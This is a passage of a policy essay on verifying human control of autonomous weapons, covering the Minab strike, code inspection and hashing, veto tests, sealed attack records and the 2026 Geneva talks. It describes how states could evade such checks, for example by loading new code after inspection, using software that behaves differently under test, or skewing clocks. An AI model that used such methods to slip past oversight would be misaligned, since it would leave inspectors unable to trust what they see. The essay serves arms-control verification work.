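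Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* complicates the view that people trust machines too much. His sources say that, for the sake of "expediency", senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If so, commanders ignored a machine's correct warning. People in a hurry might well accept a system's recommendations and dismiss its alerts, since both save time.

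Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. More flags will help only if commanders act on them. The changes suggest that the three organisations thought Maven's checks had been too weak, but they are not an admission that Maven proposed the school.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and few people dispute that. The investigators' interviews with those involved could show what that person saw, but Cohen reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the material. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 23 October.

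### The three cases against the five conditions

The table applies the conditions for a usable veto to each case, taking the anonymous accounts at face value.

| Condition | Lavender | Chinese ship | Minab school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Available, but officers had no duty to look at it | The underlying intelligence, once officials examined it | The 2019 note existed but did not reach commanders |
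| Time | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Enough, though only just | Unknown, but the building was not going anywhere |
| Means of stopping | Withhold approval | Call off the boarding | Leave the site off the list |
| Authority | Unclear for junior officers | Yes | Yes, for senior commanders |
| Readiness to disagree | Low | Low at first, then sufficient | Low, if commanders bypassed warnings |

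In every case, people could have stopped the attack, an ability that drone operators often lose to jamming. Approval failed mostly because people lacked information and were unwilling to look for it. If Israeli analysts did examine each target independently, as their directives required, the results in the Lavender column would be much better.

### Telling review from routine assent

A *refusal rate* is the share of proposed targets that people reject. It limits how many mistakes they can have caught. If software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, officers who refuse ten have let through at least 90 of the wrong ones. Officers who refused 100 targets at random would have a refusal rate of 10%, but would catch only about ten of the mistakes and reject about 90 valid targets. As with air defence vetoes, the rate means little unless we know how many of the approved and refused targets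 were valid. Reviewers could estimate this by re-examining a random sample of each without knowing the original decisions.

A commander's refusal rate also leaves out targets that analysts rejected earlier. If analysts discard 300 of the 1,000 and the commander approves the remaining 700, the commander's refusal rate is zero, even though people rejected 30% of the list. The published numbers on the Iran strikes are not enough to estimate a refusal rate, even roughly. Keating writes that the United States struck 1,000 targets on the first day, about as many as Claude reportedly suggested, but the numbers are round and the two sets of targets may not be the same.

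*Time per decision* is just as easy to misread. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but fifty reviewers working twelve-hour shifts would have 36 minutes for each, and planners may have examined many of the targets weeks earlier. A commander who approves a strike in 20 seconds may be relying on an analyst who spent all day on it. The useful figure is the total time people spent checking the evidence for one target. The variation between targets is also informative, because real review should take longer when the evidence is ambiguous. If reviewers spend no longer on a hospital next to a barracks than on a radar on an empty hill, they are probably not checking carefully.

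*Access to raw data* may be the most revealing of the three, because people who examine the evidence themselves can still add a lot. According to Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven was about 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. Current software may be far better, but an army that relies on it should be able to show newer figures. A log showing that a reviewer opened no images or intercepts would rule out an independent check, though a log showing that they opened some would not prove that they studied them. For Minab, the most useful fact would be the date of the newest picture of the building that anyone looked at before approving the strike.

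## Checking before use: inspection, tests, legal review and the rules behind them

Inspectors can examine a weapon before anyone fires it, without waiting for a leak or an accident inquiry. An inspection can show what the weapon can do, and a test with real operators can show how often they stop its mistakes. Neither can establish which mode a crew will choose later or what will happen in a particular attack. Even evidence of what a weapon can do is hard to get, because inspectors need access to equipment that armed forces keep secret.

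### Chips and chains of command inside the weapon

In *AI Verification*, a CSET paper, Mittelsteadt (2021) considers how inspectors could enforce a treaty that reserves certain functions, such as the decision to use force, for people. The inspectors would need to find out whether a weapon contains AI and whether that AI can control the reserved functions.

The least intrusive method is to look for AI chips, which are processors built to do many simple calculations at once. The inspector doesn't have to read any code. If the part of a drone that releases its weapons has no such chip, and no connection to any part that does, AI probably doesn't control the release. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a first pass, because ordinary processors can also run AI. They are often slower, but they may be enough for a small drone.

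More basically, the presence of an AI chip doesn't show whether a weapon is autonomous. The Harpy was autonomous long before such chips existed, while a lock-on drone may carry one to follow a truck that its pilot has chosen. Inspectors who search for chips could therefore pass an autonomous weapon and flag a drone that has a person in the loop.

In Mittelsteadt's other inspection method, inspectors trace where commands can come from. The owner opens some subsystems to them, as "verification zones", and keeps the rest closed. Inspectors assume that the closed parts contain AI. On an armed drone, the weapon release would be open and the fuel management could stay closed. Inspectors check which parts can send instructions to the release. If a closed part can, software might be able to fire the weapon. Engineers can prevent this by leaving out the wiring between the two parts, or by adding a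 checkpoint, a short program that passes on only authorised instructions. A checkpoint could accept target coordinates from closed software but block any order to fire.

On the Plover, the invented munition, a checkpoint might accept an order to attack only from the operator's console. The inspector would have to examine the console too, since a script on it could send the approval automatically. If both passed inspection, that would be good evidence that the weapon needs the operator's consent to attack, but not that the operator has any independent information about the target.

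Mittelsteadt admits that the subsystems of many existing weapons are too entangled to separate easily. Checkpoints may also slow a weapon down, and opening parts of it to inspectors may help hackers. He expects armies to make such changes gradually, as they design new weapons.

### Keeping the approved code in place

An inspection shows only what was in the weapon that day. To detect later changes, the inspector can keep a hash of the approved code, a short string of characters computed from it. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis become a 64-character hash, and even a small change to the text would produce a very different one. Nobody can reconstruct the code from its hash, so the inspector can store the hash without holding any secrets. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device on the weapon that periodically computes the hash and broadcasts it.

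A weapon's behaviour can change while its hash still matches. If the approved code contains all three of the Plover's modes, the crew can switch between them without altering the code or the hash. The inspector would have to include the settings in the hash, or approve only a version without the unwanted modes. The device must also read the code that the processor is running, because a cheat could run other code and keep an approved copy for the device to read. Honest owners would have trouble too, because a harmless bug fix changes the hash just as a new attack mode does.

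Mittelsteadt's other idea for continuous monitoring is to track the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers give off as they run. A sensor would learn the weapon's normal patterns during the inspection and report any unfamiliar ones afterwards, without reading the code. He cites research in which a nearly identical method detected malware more than 99% of the time. But wear, power lines and radar jamming can change the emissions, and a weapon at the front is likely to face a lot of jamming.

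The detection rate also has to be weighed against false alarms. If a weapon's sensor checked once a minute and wrongly reported a change in one check out of a thousand, it would raise about ten false alarms a week. A force with a thousand of these weapons would raise about 1,440 a day, more than inspectors could follow up.

### Why a hidden mode is so hard to rule out

The main objection to inspection has three steps.

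1. Whether a weapon waits for approval may depend on a single software setting, as on some sentry guns, so nobody can tell from outside.
2. To find the setting, an inspector has to read the code that controls firing and trace everything that can send it commands. States guard this code closely. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Turkey puts on record that nothing in the Geneva group's report should require it to share source code or training data.
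3. Even if a state opens its code and the inspector approves it, a technician can load another version as soon as the inspector leaves. Mittelsteadt concedes this.

Inspectors can therefore prove that a weapon has an autonomous mode by finding it, but they can almost never prove that the weapon won't have one later. Verification zones make the second step easier and hashes make the third easier, but both need the owner's cooperation.

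Mittelsteadt replies that verification does not have to be perfect. He borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former American deputy secretary of defense, who thought verification was good enough if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Even a fair chance of being caught may deter some cheats. But Nitze's standard suits weapons that take years to build. An army might be able to send new software to thousands of drones overnight, leaving its rivals very little time to notice.

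The objection seems nearly decisive against a treaty between enemies that bans merely possessing an autonomous mode. It is much weaker when an army inspects a weapon it is buying, because the buyer can demand the code and controls what happens to the weapon afterward.

### Reviews that states already carry out

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself and has no duty to publish the result. States rarely publish it, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether the lawyers examined every mode of the weapon or only the advertised one.

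Passing such a review does not show that a person controls each attack. Lawyers could approve the Harpy for use against isolated radars, for instance, even though nobody approves its individual dives. Some important states, including Turkey and the United States, are also not parties to the Protocol. Turkey told the Geneva group that each state should conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations, while the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

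It is also becoming harder to say what lawyers should review. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari considers a network in which a sensor finds a target, separate software confirms it and whichever weapon is available attacks. The combination may change from one attack to the next, so reviewers may not be able to say in advance what makes up the weapon system. Sensors and analysis software could need their own reviews merely because they might contribute to an attack, and Sari finds it unclear whether states intended that.

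Updates raise a similar difficulty, since a weapon may gain another mode a month after passing its review. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would have had states review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, but the final version left this out. The United States said afterwards that the group had needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications.

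American policy adds several checks to the legal review. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts, to show that a weapon works as its commanders and operators intend. If its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this senior review if an operator supervises them and they do not select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

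The Pentagon publishes these rules but has declined to discuss how they apply to particular weapons, so the public does not learn which ones have gone through senior review, what the tests found or who received a waiver.

### What a test of a veto would measure

A test can avoid much of the trouble with secret code, because it examines what the operator and the weapon do together. Suppose an army wants to check the claim that operators can stop the Plover's mistaken attacks. Testers who don't work for the maker recruit ordinary operators and give them the real console. Over several weeks the Plover, carrying a dummy warhead, begins 2,000 attacks. In 100 of them it attacks a wrong target, such as a bus, an ambulance or a friendly vehicle. The operators do not know how many wrong targets to expect, or when.

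The results might look like this:

| Stage | Wrong attacks that get this far | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The Plover begins a wrong attack | 100 | |
| The operator notices the mistake | 80 | 80% |
| The operator orders an abort in time | 70 | 88% |
| The order gets through the jamming | 42 | 60% |
| The Plover turns away | 40 | 95% |

The veto stops 40% of the wrong attacks, although each stage succeeds at least 60% of the time. A maker that tested only the last stage could truthfully advertise an abort function that works 95% of the time. The breakdown also shows the army that a better radio would help more than further training in this case.

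The testers should also count how many of the 1,900 correct attacks the operators stopped, because operators who aborted 40% of all attacks at random would get the same score.

Testers need to vary workload and jamming and report results separately for each combination. An operator who stops nearly every mistake when watching one munition over a clear link may stop very few when watching six over a failing link, and a single average would hide the difference. Wrong targets should also be as rare as is practical in the tests, because people are worse at catching the mistakes of a machine that is nearly always right. One in twenty is probably too many, and would make operators look better at catching mistakes than they are.

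Small trials are weak evidence that operators will reliably stop wrong attacks. If operators stop all 30 wrong attacks in a trial, the true rate at which they miss them could still be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would have to stop 299 wrong attacks without missing any. If one attack in twenty is wrong, that would take nearly 6,000 attacks in all. An army could run most of these in a simulator and save live flights for testing the radio link.

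Testers can check a claim that the weapon needs consent by cutting the link before the operator approves and seeing whether the weapon fires. This test is easy to repeat, but it cannot rule out a hidden mode that changes the weapon's behaviour during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test, and a weapon could have similar software. Testers can make such cheating harder by taking weapons from units' stocks and choosing the test site themselves.

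Armies could adapt trials they already run to test human control. In 2026, Ukraine tested guided drones on a course. If it had added some civilian trucks and had pilots call off any mistaken attacks, the trial would have produced evidence about control as well as accuracy.

### Putting the test in the contract

A maker has most reason to cooperate before it is paid. A 2026 SIPRI report makes a related case for procurement in general. Its summary, in UNODA's programme for the March session in Geneva, describes procurement as the stage when states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out other checks. States are changing their procurement rules to adopt military AI faster, and the report examines why and how they should use these changes to implement their legal duties and policy commitments.

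A contract for the Plover could make payment depend on a minimum score in a veto test. It could require the maker to list every software mode, including disabled ones, and to give the buyer's engineers the code that controls firing. It could also require a new test whenever that code changes. Navigation updates could go ahead without a new test if the navigation code is properly separate from the firing code, which gives the buyer its own reason to want verification zones.

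Speed is the main argument against this. An army whose drones are failing because of a new jammer wants the fix this week, and a trial with thousands of simulated attacks could delay it. A short test after each update and a full one every few months may be a reasonable compromise, though a dangerous change could go unnoticed between full tests.

Buyers can impose terms that either add or remove limits on how a system is used. DoDaam added human approval to its sentry gun because customers asked for it, while in 2026 the Pentagon required its AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A contract protects an army from its supplier but does not restrain an army that wants the autonomous mode.

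### What the Geneva talks settled in 2026

International rules could restrain the army itself, but the proposed rules became weaker during the year. The GGE's report, adopted on 4 September, keeps a requirement for human control and judgment to comply with the laws of war, but has none for traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists traceability among the terms removed from the final version, along with predictability, reliability and explainability.

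Traceability was not in the December draft but was in the June 2026 version. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a South Korean magazine's comparison of the June and final texts, describes the argument that followed. Russia, India and Israel said it was unclear what terms such as traceability meant. A representative of the University of Nottingham defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Italy called traceability and explainability important safeguards against unintended attacks. Turkey objected that a system that learns can't be expected to be absolutely predictable, and Pakistan replied that no one was asking for absolute predictability.

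The day before adoption, the chair tried to save the disputed paragraph by explaining its terms more fully, according to an automatic transcript (the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), but the attempt failed. The same magazine reports that the final text also lost the limit on how many attacks a weapon may carry out autonomously and the rule against a weapon substantially changing its own mission without human approval. In August, the ICRC had urged states in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to keep the draft's detailed measures on human control and its requirement for testing in realistic and variable conditions. After the adoption, France said the technical details of testing were still missing, among other things.

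The surviving requirement for human control is about as loose as the one in the December draft. States argued over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement", because under the second version a machine might exercise the control. They appear to have chosen the second version, since both the United States and Turkey used it in their statements on the text. Turkey added that the phrase does not require constant, direct control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting held days later, records Russia saying that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

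The report's description of an autonomous weapon is stricter than American policy. It depends on what the system can do, and the chair put on record that the designers' purpose makes no difference. A weapon with a dormant autonomous mode would therefore probably count as autonomous, so hidden modes would matter legally. But each state would still review its own weapons.

The CCW's member states met in November to decide what to do with the report, and most wanted to negotiate a treaty. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the proposal at about two in the morning on the final night was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three the text used "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Løvold favours a treaty, but Jurist, a legal news service, describes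 the outcome similarly. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding.

The United States favoured voluntary norms. In September it had proposed that states exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons, which would be a modest form of disclosure. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and argues that existing law is enough. Turkey said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block a text.

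### Who could compel disclosure

No international body can make a state open its weapons to inspection or publish its tests. The Geneva instrument will not change that before 2028, and may never do so. For now, disclosure depends mainly on national institutions.

Legislatures are best placed to check these claims because they approve the money and can hear secret evidence. The US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report periodically, until the end of 2029, to the congressional defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The committees could ask for the results of veto tests at the same time. Export licensing offices could deny a licence to any maker that refuses to list its weapon's modes. Courts can order governments to produce documents, but governments often resist on grounds of national security.

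Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew that 40% of abort orders failed under a certain kind of jamming would know which jammer to build. A ministry could give such figures to legislators in private and still publish how many weapons it classes as autonomous, how many waivers it has granted, and what share of wrong attacks its operators stopped when the link was not jammed.

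## Checking after use: sealed records of each attack

Since an army can replace approved code as soon as an inspector leaves, Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 a treaty that would have inspectors check attacks instead of code. Under their treaty, a person would have to select the target and order the attack every time an armed drone or other remotely operated weapon used force. Each attack would leave a record that the state could keep secret but could not later alter without detection.

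Gubrud defended the scheme in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014), and Altmann set out a slightly revised version in *Verification Is Possible* (2024).

Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell banned Soviet SS-20 nuclear missiles from SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement can reveal in advance that an AI system will do harm. Gubrud and Altmann rely instead on evidence gathered during the attack.

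### What the console and the weapon record

| | At the operator's console | On the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| National "black box" | Video and data shown to the operator, video of the operator's hands, commands, and codes for the operator and commander | The firing or launch, its time, and data from the weapon |
| Open "glass box" | A hash of the console record and the time of the order to attack | A hash of the weapon's data, the time of firing, and a copy of the console's code |

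The console record starts just before the operator selects the target and ends shortly after the order to attack. Gubrud and Altmann suggested storing the identity codes in physical keys that the operator and commander must guard. The weapon would not work without these keys.

The state keeps the black boxes. The glass boxes, so called because their hardware and software are open to examination, hold only time stamps and hashes, which are short codes that change if any part of a record changes. A hash and its time stamp together form a *use-of-force identifier*. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its identifier over the radio link to the glass box on the weapon. If inspectors later find the identifier there, they know that this weapon was in contact with this console.

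An international body would collect the identifiers during regular visits or over a secure connection from a national server. On visits, its inspectors would also check that the glass boxes worked and were properly installed. Some months later, once the data could no longer affect the fighting, the body would ask for the original records of certain attacks. It would recompute their hashes and compare them with the ones it already held. If they matched, the state had handed over the same records it sealed at the time.

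The seal fully protects a record only once someone outside the state holds its hash. Until then, a state that broke into its own glass box could replace both the record and its hash. Transferring hashes frequently is therefore safer than collecting them on annual visits, although a national server gives the state another machine to tamper with.

### One attack, second by second

The Dunlin, a hypothetical drone, fires small missiles and then flies home. Its operator selects a truck at 14:05:12.0 and orders the attack at 14:05:31.4. The order travels over the link, and the missile leaves the drone at 14:05:32.0. The console's identifier arrives just afterwards.

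The first row below shows this attack, and the others show what inspectors might find instead.

| Target selected | Attack ordered | Missile leaves | Console's code on the drone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05:12.0 | 14:05:31.4 | 14:05:32.0 | Yes | Pass |
| 14:05:12.0 | 14:05:31.4 | 14:05:30.9 | Yes | Fail: the missile left before the order |
| 14:05:33.0 | 14:05:31.4 | 14:05:32.0 | Yes | Fail: the operator selected a target only after ordering the attack |
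| No entry | No entry | 14:05:32.0 | No | Fail, unless the console's recorder broke down |
| 14:05:12.0 | 14:05:31.4 | 14:05:32.0 | No | Unresolved: the link may have failed just after the order |
| 14:05:31.2 | 14:05:31.4 | 14:05:32.0 | Yes | Pass, but with only 0.2 seconds between selection and order |

The international body could compare the times of order and launch for every attack, because both are in the glass boxes. The time of selection is only in the original record, so the body would find the problems in the third and last rows only if it asked for that record.

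The test also depends on two clocks agreeing. If the Dunlin's clock were 0.7 seconds slow, the attack in the first row would wrongly fail, because the missile would appear to leave a tenth of a second before the order. If someone set the clock 0.6 seconds fast to cheat, the violation in the second row would pass. Inspectors could allow a small margin for accidental errors, but a computer can fire within that margin, so the boxes would need accurate clocks that keep time under jamming.

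### What one altered bit does

Computers store the letters "b" and "c" as codes that differ in a single bit. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "b" begins 3e23e816 and the hash of "c" begins 2e7d2c03. If an official changes one pixel in a large video file, or moves the recorded time of the order to attack half a second earlier, the new hash will not match the one that the international body holds. No one knows a practical way to construct a different record with the same SHA-256 hash.

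A mismatch proves that the record has changed, but not who changed it or why. A failing disk can also alter a record, so an honest state would need good backups. It could also divide each record into pieces and seal each one separately, so that one damaged frame would not invalidate the whole video. Gubrud and Altmann want states to be able to reveal only selected details to an inquiry, and separate seals would help with this because a single hash of the whole record can be checked only by someone who has the whole record.

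### Weapons destroyed in the attack

A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so it can't bring back its glass box. Altmann proposes that it instead send its data to the control station immediately before the attack. The station would then store the data and compute both hashes.

The Plover, the invented munition from earlier sections, takes 15 seconds to dive and has a one-second radio delay each way. If its operator orders an attack at 09:14:41, the Plover receives the order at 09:14:42, starts its dive and reports back. The report arrives at 09:14:43, 14 seconds before impact. If the link survives that long, the station has a record of the Plover's sensor data from the start of the dive, but it may have no record of the last seconds.

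This variant is cheaper, because nobody has to fit a sealed recorder to a drone that will explode. It is also weaker, because both halves of the record are kept in one place, under one state's control. A forger would need to deceive only the equipment at the control station, and inspectors would have no surviving weapon to compare the record with. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need work. This gap is serious because most attack drones in Ukraine are of this kind.

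### How many records to check

The international body couldn't study every attack in a large war. Altmann suggests that it choose some at random and investigate others on challenge, when there is reason for suspicion. One reason would be that a weapon reacted faster than a person could, a sign Kallenborn also mentions. Another would be that a swarm split into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could control.

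Suppose that 2% of a state's recorded attacks lacked human control. A record chosen at random then has a 98% chance of being clean, and the chance that 100 such records are all clean is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Checking 150 records raises it to about 95%. Rarer violations take far more work to find.

| Share of attacks without human control | Chance of finding one in 100 records | Chance of finding one in 150 records | Records needed for a 95% chance |
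|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99% | over 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 87% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 63% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 18% | 26% | 1,497 |

The size of the war hardly affects these numbers. If a state carried out 819,737 attacks, as many as Ukraine's successful drone strikes in 2025, and 2% of them (about 16,400) lacked human control, 150 random checks would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The international body has to choose the records itself, though, because a state that picked its own sample could easily leave out the violations.

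The calculation holds only if every attack leaves a record and reviewers recognise every violation in those records. If reviewers recognised only half of the violations, a true rate of 2% would be as hard to detect as a rate of 1%, so they would need 299 records instead of 149. If the missing records were exactly those of the uncontrolled attacks, reviewers could check every existing record and find no violations.

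### Missing records, lost links and refusals

Counting ammunition would expose some missing records. If a unit received 500 missiles, has 380 left and can show records for 118 launches, two missiles are unaccounted for. Counting works much less well for cheap drones, because many of them crash or disappear without hitting anything.

*Building a Cryptographic Flight Recorder for Military AI*, a 2026 blog post, describes a record format, maintained by the VeritasChain Standards Organization, in which each new record includes the hash of the previous one. This would also help, because nobody could delete a record from the middle of the chain unnoticed. The format also requires a human decision, such as approval or rejection, for every strike that software recommends. But if somebody switches off the recorder before an attack, the chain won't reveal that attack.

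Jamming would leave gaps in the records of many properly approved attacks. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attacks lacked human control, and that jamming interrupted the records of 400 properly approved ones. If the records of the 20 violations are also incomplete, inspectors face 420 suspicious cases, of which fewer than one in twenty is a violation. A state that wanted to cheat could cut its own link and blame enemy jamming.

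States might also refuse to hand over the original records, which a hash cannot prevent. If a treaty let states withhold even 2% of their records on security grounds, a state in which 2% of attacks lacked human control could hide every violation. A treaty would probably have to treat an unexplained refusal as a failed check, or let a small group of inspectors with security clearance examine the sensitive records on the state's own premises.

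Gubrud and Altmann reply that states would gain from cooperating, since they could refute false accusations and encourage others to comply. Turkey could have used such records in the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya, if operators had approved every attack. Gubrud adds that even suspicious cases should be enough to deter violations, because a state would risk exposure for an uncertain military benefit. This argument seems more convincing for a state that values its reputation than for one already fighting a war that other states condemn.

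Gubrud and Altmann also reply that the scheme reveals very little. They say anyone who stole the body's database would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes but not of the time stamps. A thief who knew when each console had ordered attacks could work out how busy each unit was and when it tended to be quiet. The glass boxes could hide the times until the fighting had moved on, but the body would then have to wait to compare order and launch.

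### What a genuine record cannot show

A complete, unaltered record proves that the console received a command. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving who gave it is difficult, so they want identity keys and a video of the operator's hands. These make forgery harder, but they don't show whether the operator understood what was on the screen.

The record is better evidence of how much time the operator had than of the other conditions for a usable veto. It also preserves the picture, so a reviewer can see whether anyone could have recognised the truck in it. It provides very little evidence of whether the operator felt free to disagree. A large set of records would be more informative than one, because an operator who approves 300 targets in a row, each within two seconds, is probably not examining them.

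When a commander approves a strike, the VeritasChain software records whether they reviewed the estimate of civilian harm, but the sample code sets that answer to "true" unless somebody changes it. The code also marks every recommended strike as complying with the rules of engagement, without testing whether it does. Both entries would go into the hash, so an investigator could later confirm that nobody had altered them. But the entries would not be evidence that anyone had read the estimate or checked the rules.

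The scheme also works better for weapons that need an operator's consent to fire than for those that fire unless the operator vetoes the attack, because consent leaves an order that inspectors can look for before the launch. Under a veto system, a proper engagement may involve no human action, so the record would have to show that the operator had received the warning and that the abort control worked. Even then, inspectors couldn't tell an operator who agreed with the attack from one who had fallen asleep, unless the video showed the operator's face.

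### Exempting defences against missiles

Gubrud and Altmann would allow automatic fire against incoming missiles and shells when people are too slow to respond. The weapon must be protecting a vehicle or place with people in it, be supervised by an accountable person, and never select people as targets. If there is time for a human decision, the weapon must wait for one until "imperative safety reasons" compel it to fire. Altmann gives the Phalanx ship gun as an example of a permitted exception.

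For the two missiles in the earlier illustration, the waiting rule would require the defence to hold its fire for up to about 10 seconds and about 58 seconds respectively, unless the operator approved sooner. The treaty would need to settle whether safety includes leaving time for a second shot. If it does, defences could fire much earlier, and operators would lose much of the time the rule is meant to give them.

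Sealed records could help enforce this rule. The console could record when the warning appeared, what the operator saw, and the latest moment the system calculated it could safely fire. A defence that fired without approval three seconds into a 58-second window would have broken the rule, even if it destroyed a real missile. Gubrud and Altmann want permitted defensive weapons to have safeguards too, but in 2024 Altmann still listed these weapons as a matter for further study.

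The exemption would not prevent misidentification. Patriot's automatic mode might have met most of the conditions in April 2003, when a false missile track led it to shoot down an American F/A-18.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) warn against a single standard of control for every weapon, because milder control may be enough for some defensive systems. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defence. Inspectors could easily check this delay from time stamps, but time stamps would not show whether the operator looked at anything during those five seconds.

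The ICRC (2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. An incoming missile is such an object, so this rule could permit many of the same defences without an explicit exemption. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

### Cost, and starting without a treaty

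Altmann argues that the technology is not a serious obstacle, because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks and the additional software is in widespread use. A rough calculation supports him on storage. Two one-minute videos at five megabits per second take up 75 megabytes, so 819,737 attacks would need about 61 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard disks. If each attack also produced two 32-byte hashes and two 8-byte time stamps, the international body would need to store only about 66 megabytes for the whole year. Installing and inspecting boxes at thousands of control stations near a front would cost far more than the disks.

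Altmann thinks the main problem is political will, and events in Geneva support his view. The scheme checks compliance with a rule that a person must order each attack, but the expert group did not agree on such a rule. Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the text's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard. The December draft would have required states to investigate possible violations through effective internal mechanisms, but it did not provide for an outside body to receive the evidence.

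Altmann therefore suggests that states could begin voluntarily. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording was authentic. *Verification Without a Treaty*, a UNIDIR report by Patton and Podvig (2025), also covers voluntary approaches in arms control, disarmament and space security.

He also called for tests, first in simulations and later on real equipment with the help of governments. He pointed to the UK-Norway Initiative, in which the two countries practised verifying the dismantling of a nuclear warhead without revealing its secrets. No trial of glass boxes on weapons appears to have taken place by early December 2026. The VeritasChain format comes with sample code but no reported military trial. The code also uses a stand-in for digital signatures, which an outsider could check only with the same secret key that creates them.

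In June 2026 two American senators proposed bills that move a little closer to the record-keeping part of the idea. The bills would require the Pentagon to keep records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions, in enough detail to review an engagement afterwards. Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI in choosing or attacking targets, and also calls for "secure logging". Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks would usually be exempt from its advance review, but not from its record-keeping requirements. This is sensible, because a system can log its actions even when there is no time to ask permission.

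Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require records only "to the maximum extent practicable". But it would create a central collection of incidents, including near misses and cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if no attack followed. The collection would include successful vetoes, which are largely missing from the public evidence on air defence. Congress would receive the findings in classified briefings.

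Neither bill requires the Pentagon to give hashes to anyone outside it, so legislators would have to trust that the records they saw were the original ones. A government auditor could hold the hashes without any treaty. If an army gave the auditor a hash for every attack the same day, it could still decide which recordings to publish, but the auditor would know how many it had held back.

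## Checking from outside: wreckage, radio signals and open sources

Sealed records exist only if a state agrees to make them, but anyone who finds a crashed drone can collect its parts, and anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can record a drone's radio signals. Arms inspectors traditionally look for factories and special materials, such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Kallenborn argues that this won't work for autonomous weapons, which require so little specialized equipment that hobbyists have built self-targeting paintball turrets at home. He wants investigators to study how a weapon behaves in combat and what remains of it afterwards. His essay draws on *Sherlock Drone*, an article on drone forensics that he wrote with Marcel Plichta for the RUSI Journal.

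### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | When it is strongest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio receiver | When it is missing, which suggests that nobody could send commands | The crash destroyed it, or the pilot used a fibre-optic cable |
| AI chip | When it is missing, which suggests that the drone could not recognise targets | An ordinary processor did the same work |
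| Flight log | When it survives and shows what commands arrived | The drone did not log every command |
| Readable code | When it contains instructions to find and attack targets | The crew did not use that function |
| Reaction speed | When the drone reacts faster than a pilot could | The pilot had already locked on to the target |
| Number of drones | When there are more than the available pilots could steer | The drones were flying pre-programmed routes to fixed points |

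A missing receiver is the best physical evidence that nobody controlled a drone after launch, because nobody could have sent it a signal to approve or stop its attack. The drone could still have been flying to a fixed point that a person had chosen, as older cruise missiles did.

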